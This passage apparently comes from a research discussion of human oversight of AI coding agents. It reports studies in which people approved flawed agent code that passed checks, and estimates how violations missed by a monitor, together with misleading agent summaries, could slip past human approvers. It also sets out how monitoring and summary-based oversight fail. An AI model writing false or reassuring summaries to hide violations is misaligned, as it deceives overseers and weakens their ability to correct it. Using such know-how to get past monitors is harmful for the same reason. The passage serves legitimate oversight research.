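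The closest larger test, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), used a reassuring signal instead of a written summary. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code sometimes contained an error but passed the automatic checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

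People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the error and 5.8 on the others. Some may have stopped early because the checks passed, but the study had no version without checks, so it can't show how many errors people would have missed anyway. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these errors and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%.

Seeing the agent fail made little lasting difference. People fixed about 39% of the hidden errors before they had seen a visible failure in the same round of tasks and 40% after one. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden error came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that an approver who catches a false summary may soon trust summaries again.

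By a rough calculation, violations that the monitor misses could remove nearly half of the ledger's apparent advantage over the log. Suppose the monitor misses seven of 120 violations, as in its own test, and the prompt makes those seven look harmless. If people approve them as often as legitimate requests (85.8%) and approve the other 113 at the rate in the experiment (24.2%), they would approve about 28% of all violations, compared with 32.5% for the log. However, gaps in the monitor's records could make the log misleading too.

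Linking each statement to its evidence is meant to prevent this, but people have to follow the links. In another of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, some people didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, and some accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting evidence. A test of false summaries should record what people open as well as what they decide. It should also show another group only the logs for the same cases, to find out whether false summaries hide violations that people would otherwise catch.
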